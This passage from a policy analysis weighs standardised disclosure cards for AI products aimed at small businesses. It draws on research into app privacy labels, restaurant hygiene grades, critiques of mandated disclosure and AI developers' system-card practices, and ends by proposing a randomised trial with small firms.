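The closest precedent for the FSB's card is the privacy label on a phone app. Apple has required one since December 2020 and Google since July 2022. Both labels are short and standardised, and the app's developer fills them in. They cover what data an app collects and what it does with them, which is also much of what small firms want to know about AI.

Evidence on how many people read app privacy labels is mixed. *Exploring the Effectiveness of Google Play Store's Privacy Transparency Channels* (2025) reports that 52.6% of 190 participants said they had often checked Google's label before installing an app, compared with 43.7% for the privacy policy. People may overstate such habits. An earlier interview study of 24 iPhone users found that most did not know Apple's labels existed.

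People who do read a label can still miss important details. Lin, Birrell and Juneja (2023), in *Data Safety vs. App Privacy*, watched 12 Android users and 12 iPhone users read labels for three apps and then asked them factual questions. Google puts many of the details under headings that users must tap to open, and most of the Android users never did. They were also surprised by Google's definitions. For example, an app can pass data to its service providers without counting the data as "shared". A card for AI products would face the same problem. If its definition of "shared" excluded service providers, a supplier could truthfully write "not shared" while sending every customer's message to the developer of the underlying model.

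Even so, Apple's privacy labels seem to have changed which apps people installed. Bian, Ma and Tang (2023), in *The Supply and Demand for Data Privacy*, studied the 10,000 most downloaded apps of 2020. They used the Android versions as a control group because these had no such labels when Apple's appeared. Weekly downloads of the iPhone versions fell by 14% and revenue by 15%, relative to the Android versions. The effect was 2.2 times as large for apps that tracked users as for those that did not, and apps that collected the least data had no significant drop.

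A 14% fall is compatible with low awareness, since it requires only about one potential customer in seven to turn away. But some of the fall may be due to a change Apple made in April 2021, when it began making apps ask permission before tracking people. This made it harder to find new iPhone customers through targeted advertising. Apps that collect a lot of data probably relied more on such advertising, so the larger effect on them fits either explanation.

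Bian and colleagues also found a weaker effect for popular, established apps, which are harder to replace. This matters for AI because a few large companies supply most of the leading models. A firm can learn from a label that its supplier trains on customers' text, but it will change supplier only if a rival offers better terms and works with the firm's other software.

The labels' main weakness is that many are wrong.

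| What researchers compared | Apps | Result |
|---|---|---|
| iPhone labels with what the apps did | 5,102 | 67% inconsistent |
| iPhone labels with the apps' privacy policies | About 105,000 that had both | 88% with possible discrepancies |
| Android labels with the apps' privacy policies | 40 leading apps | Almost 80% inconsistent |

The figures come from earlier studies that Lin and colleagues summarise. *Lalaine* (2022), the source of the top row, examined both the apps' code and the data they sent. *The Overview of Privacy Labels and their Compatibility with Privacy Policies* (2023) compared apps sold in both stores and found that 51.5% had different labels in each. Some of these differences may be innocent, because Apple and Google use different definitions and an app may behave differently on each phone. Interviews with 12 app developers also revealed honest mistakes, such as misreading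 Apple's terms or forgetting what third-party software collects.

Customers are unlikely to suspect such errors. *Honesty is the Best Policy* (2023) criticises Apple for not vetting the labels and cites earlier research in which people assumed somebody had verified this kind of information. They were more likely to think they had misunderstood a label than that it was wrong.

False labels would be harder to catch on AI products than on phone apps. Researchers can check an app's label against the data they see leaving the phone. With a chatbot, the text always goes to the provider, and nobody outside can see whether the provider deletes it after 30 days or trains on it. A card that lists storage periods would therefore need either an auditor with access to the provider's systems or penalties heavy enough to discourage false statements.

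### The dispute over restaurant grades

In 1998 Los Angeles County began grading restaurants A, B or C for hygiene and making them display the grade. In 2003 the economists Ginger Zhe Jin and Phillip Leslie reported that hospital admissions for food-borne illness had fallen by 20% compared with the rest of California. The grades were easy to understand and apparently kept people out of hospital. Restaurant grading is the "poster child" of simplified disclosure, according to an abstract posted by NYU Privacy Research Group.

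Sixteen years later, Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, re-examined the finding with more hospital records and new data on illnesses that doctors must report, and concluded that it did not hold up. The largest salmonella outbreak in California's history had hit the south of the state in the years before grading began. Illness then fell sharply across Southern California in 1998, including in counties that had not changed their grading. When Ho and colleagues applied the original method to those counties, they found the same apparent benefit.

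Jin and Leslie (2019) defended their conclusion in a reply titled *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*. They still found a marked fall in Los Angeles compared with central and northern California, but acknowledged that it was not statistically significant compared with the rest of the south. Since the outbreak was in the south, the southern comparison seems fairer, and it gives the 20% figure little support. The grades may still have had an effect. A few outbreaks account for most hospital admissions, and Ho and colleagues warn that better methods might miss even a substantial effect.

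There is better evidence that hygiene scores influence customers. *Digitizing Disclosure*, a study conducted with San Francisco and the review site Yelp, found that posting scores online reduced purchase intentions by 12% for restaurants with low scores, relative to others. When the researchers added an alert only for restaurants with poor conditions, intentions fell by a further 9%. Restaurants with an alert were also less likely to get a second one, so the alert may have improved hygiene as well as steering customers away.

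The Yelp result suggests that a warning shown when people choose an AI product would work better than another document. Before someone pays for a personal subscription, the developer could tell them that it may train on their text unless they change a setting. The manager of the dental practice would be much more likely to see this than a line in a system card. A similar warning about accuracy would be harder to write because there is no agreed threshold for a dangerously inaccurate chatbot, as there is in a city's hygiene inspections.

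### The case against mandated disclosure

Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider, both law professors, make a much broader argument against this kind of regulation in their 2014 book *More Than You Wanted to Know*. A disclosure works only if lawmakers ask for the right facts, companies report them properly, and customers then notice, read, understand and use them. If half of customers notice a disclosure, half of those understand it, and half of those act on it, only one in eight will decide differently. Customers also face disclosures from banks, doctors, websites and landlords, so even a good one competes with many others for attention.

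Ben-Shahar and Schneider think shortening the documents doesn't remove the difficulty, because the subject is still complicated. They think people usually want advice from someone they trust instead of data to analyse. They also warn that lawmakers may choose disclosure requirements over rules that would do more, because requiring disclosure costs a legislature little and offends few people.

Research on apps found that most people interviewed missed important details in the labels and that many companies filled the labels in wrongly. In the DSIT interviews, some businesses asked for a list of approved AI tools instead of more information. However, participants in Erlei and colleagues' study made good use of a single number, and in the app research, downloads fell. A short disclosure seems to work best when it answers one question that matters to the buyer and a better option is available.

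Defenders of disclosure reply that journalists, insurers, consumer groups and large buyers can read the documents on the public's behalf and pass on their conclusions. Ho argues in *Fudging the nudge* that detailed inspection records let such intermediaries check how well a food-safety programme works and explain it to consumers more persuasively. He quotes the law professor Sam Issacharoff, who wants regulation that would "promote a market for intermediaries".

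Intermediaries already read AI safety documents. Simula's researchers found weak spots in Anthropic's cards that a shop owner could not have found, and Which? has turned expert judgements of chatbots into scores for consumers. An insurer could use a supplier's error rates to set a premium, and the FSB could compile a list of products with acceptable terms for its members. All of them would want more detail than a one-page card contains. The FSB's card and the full technical document therefore serve different purposes, and neither could fully replace the other.

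This reply is weaker where companies can treat informed customers differently. If a shop sells everyone the same kettle, a few careful buyers can force the shop to improve it for everyone. But AI companies sell separate plans. The banks that objected to Anthropic's 30-day retention rule obtained a special arrangement for eligible business customers, while personal subscribers stayed on the consumer terms. Intermediaries acting for small firms would have to look at the plans those firms buy.

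Ben-Shahar and Schneider's argument is also a weaker objection to disclosures about catastrophic risk than to the FSB's card. A biosecurity official reads 31 pages on weapons tests as part of the job, and can act on them without needing large numbers of customers to do the same.

### Why developers run the tests they do

Customers' reactions would also affect what developers choose to measure. In September 2025, Reuel and colleagues interviewed ten people from for-profit and non-profit developers about social-impact evaluations, such as tests for bias or privacy leaks. One interviewee from a for-profit developer said that these often run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". Another gave compliance and reducing the company's exposure to risk as reasons for running them.

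Fear of embarrassment can lead companies to test for a problem, but it can also lead them to leave a subject out of their reports. The interviewees said tests for hate speech and similar content were a high priority for this reason. However, one said that bias was "something we downplay" in the current political climate, and another said that companies left out environmental impacts to avoid looking bad. If these accounts are typical, developers will publish unflattering error rates only when customers insist on them or a law requires them. Ten interviews can't show how common this attitude is, and the quotation about adoption and regulation is one person's view.

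The recent history of OpenAI's system cards fits that view fairly well. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT contributed to his death. In September the US Federal Trade Commission ordered OpenAI and six other companies to explain how they tested and monitored their chatbots' effects on children and teenagers. In October California passed a law requiring companion chatbots to have procedures for users who express suicidal thoughts, with extra protections for minors. Later that month OpenAI published an addendum to its GPT-5 system card with tests for mental-health emergencies and emotional reliance on the chatbot, and said it would make these tests a standard part of its evaluations.

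OpenAI then included dedicated tests for under-18s in its August 2026 card for GPT-5.6, describing them as its first. The order of events suggests, but doesn't prove, that legal and public pressure mattered. OpenAI might have planned some of the tests anyway, and its earlier cards had already included tests of whether models would help with self-harm.

The new section also shows that adding a subject doesn't guarantee a clear answer about it. On difficult conversations about eating disorders, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.808, compared with 0.635 for the previous ChatGPT model. On age-restricted goods and dangerous challenges, it scored 0.865, up from 0.725. OpenAI describes the second result as a gain, but also says it found no statistically significant differences from the earlier models in these tests. It doesn't state how many conversations it used, so a parent can't tell whether the model improved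 or OpenAI tested too few cases to know.

### Whether everyday tests would displace others

Anthropic and others who favour a narrow focus have reason to worry about staff time. One of Reuel and colleagues' interviewees said that developing a new evaluation is "incredibly time consuming", and another complained of a lack of research staff. The work also continues after a test is ready. OpenAI had to replace its standard tests for disallowed content because its models were scoring too close to the maximum for the results to show progress. A developer that promised error rates for bookkeeping would likewise have to keep replacing the questions.

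How much widening disclosures would take from work on catastrophic risk depends on who does it. A lawyer and an engineer can write down how long the company stores text without taking time from tests of a model's knowledge of viruses. Reliability tests could take more, because they may need the same AI graders, simulated workplaces and computing power as alignment assessments. Everything in a card also competes for the time of the executives who approve a release, and for the days or weeks between the end of training and the launch.

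The disclosure laws in California and New York give catastrophic-risk work some protection. If developers give priority to what regulators demand, a new duty to report error rates would be more likely to displace voluntary work, such as tests for bias, than tests for weapons. Parts of catastrophic-risk work that the laws do not specify, such as how many days an outside evaluator gets with a model, are less protected. Any new duty would also burden smaller developers more, as Reuel and colleagues point out, because they have fewer people to share the work.

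Severe risks still fill more than half of OpenAI's August card, while the under-18 and mental-health tests take up about three pages, so there is no sign in the card that severe risks have become an afterthought. A month later, OpenAI opened its public overview of Astra with the model's "Critical" cybersecurity rating. But page counts are poor evidence of effort, because a team could report a six-month weapons test in one paragraph and an afternoon's automatic scores in ten pages.

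### Buried warnings and false reassurance

A serious finding can get lost among many minor ones when a document covers more subjects. If a card reported error rates for 20 kinds of office work before it came to sabotage, a journalist with an hour to read it might never reach the sabotage. But developers can bury findings even in documents that leave out the information small businesses want, as Anthropic did with its test of whether models guess passwords. The order of the material and the quality of the summary probably matter more than the number of subjects. A rule that the summary must begin with the most serious results would address most of this danger.

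A short label can mislead in the opposite way. A café owner who sees a card with green marks for data storage, training and ownership could reasonably conclude that the product is safe in general, although the card does not cover cyberattacks or weapons. In de Almeida and colleagues' experiments, even a simple mark raised trust in the whole system. An overall grade would be more misleading, because a model with excellent privacy terms and dangerous hacking abilities might be graded average.

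Leaving severe risks off the label would do the café owner little harm as a customer, since choosing another chatbot gives almost no protection against a pandemic. The omission matters more politically, because voters like the owner may put less pressure on politicians if every AI product carries a reassuring mark. The more immediate risk for the business is that staff check ordinary answers less carefully. A label can reduce both risks by naming what it covers, for example "data terms" instead of "trustworthy AI", and by stating in one line, with a link, that the developer reports severe risks elsewhere.

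A trial with small firms could test several of these claims. Researchers could randomly give each firm one of four things: the documents developers publish now, a one-page card, the card with the full documents behind it, or a recommendation from a body such as the FSB. Each firm would then choose between plans for a realistic job, such as answering customers' emails, where only one plan met its confidentiality duties. The researchers would record each firm's choice and how long it took. They would then ask what the firm believed about severe risks, and plant a few errors in the AI's answers to see whether staff with a reassuring card caught fewer of them.

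With 200 firms in each group, such a trial would have about an 85% chance of detecting a rise from 40% to 55% in the share of firms that chose the right plan. Detecting a rise to only 45% would take around 1,500 firms per group, which may be more than any sponsor would fund. If the recommendation worked as well as the card and took less time, Ben-Shahar and Schneider's case for advice over data would look strong. If firms with the card chose better but missed more errors, the card would need a plainer warning about accuracy.

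To settle the question of diverted effort, developers would have to give an auditor their staff hours and computing budgets by subject, from before and after they added a new kind of test. Trials with customers can't answer it. OpenAI's introduction of under-18 tests would be a good first case. If its work on weapons and cyberattack risks continued at the same pace, and outside evaluators had as much time with the models as before, it would be hard to argue that adding a few pages for ordinary users makes catastrophes more likely. Anthropic would have a much stronger case for keeping the card narrow and publishing the other facts elsewhere if that work slowed and hiring did not make up the difference.
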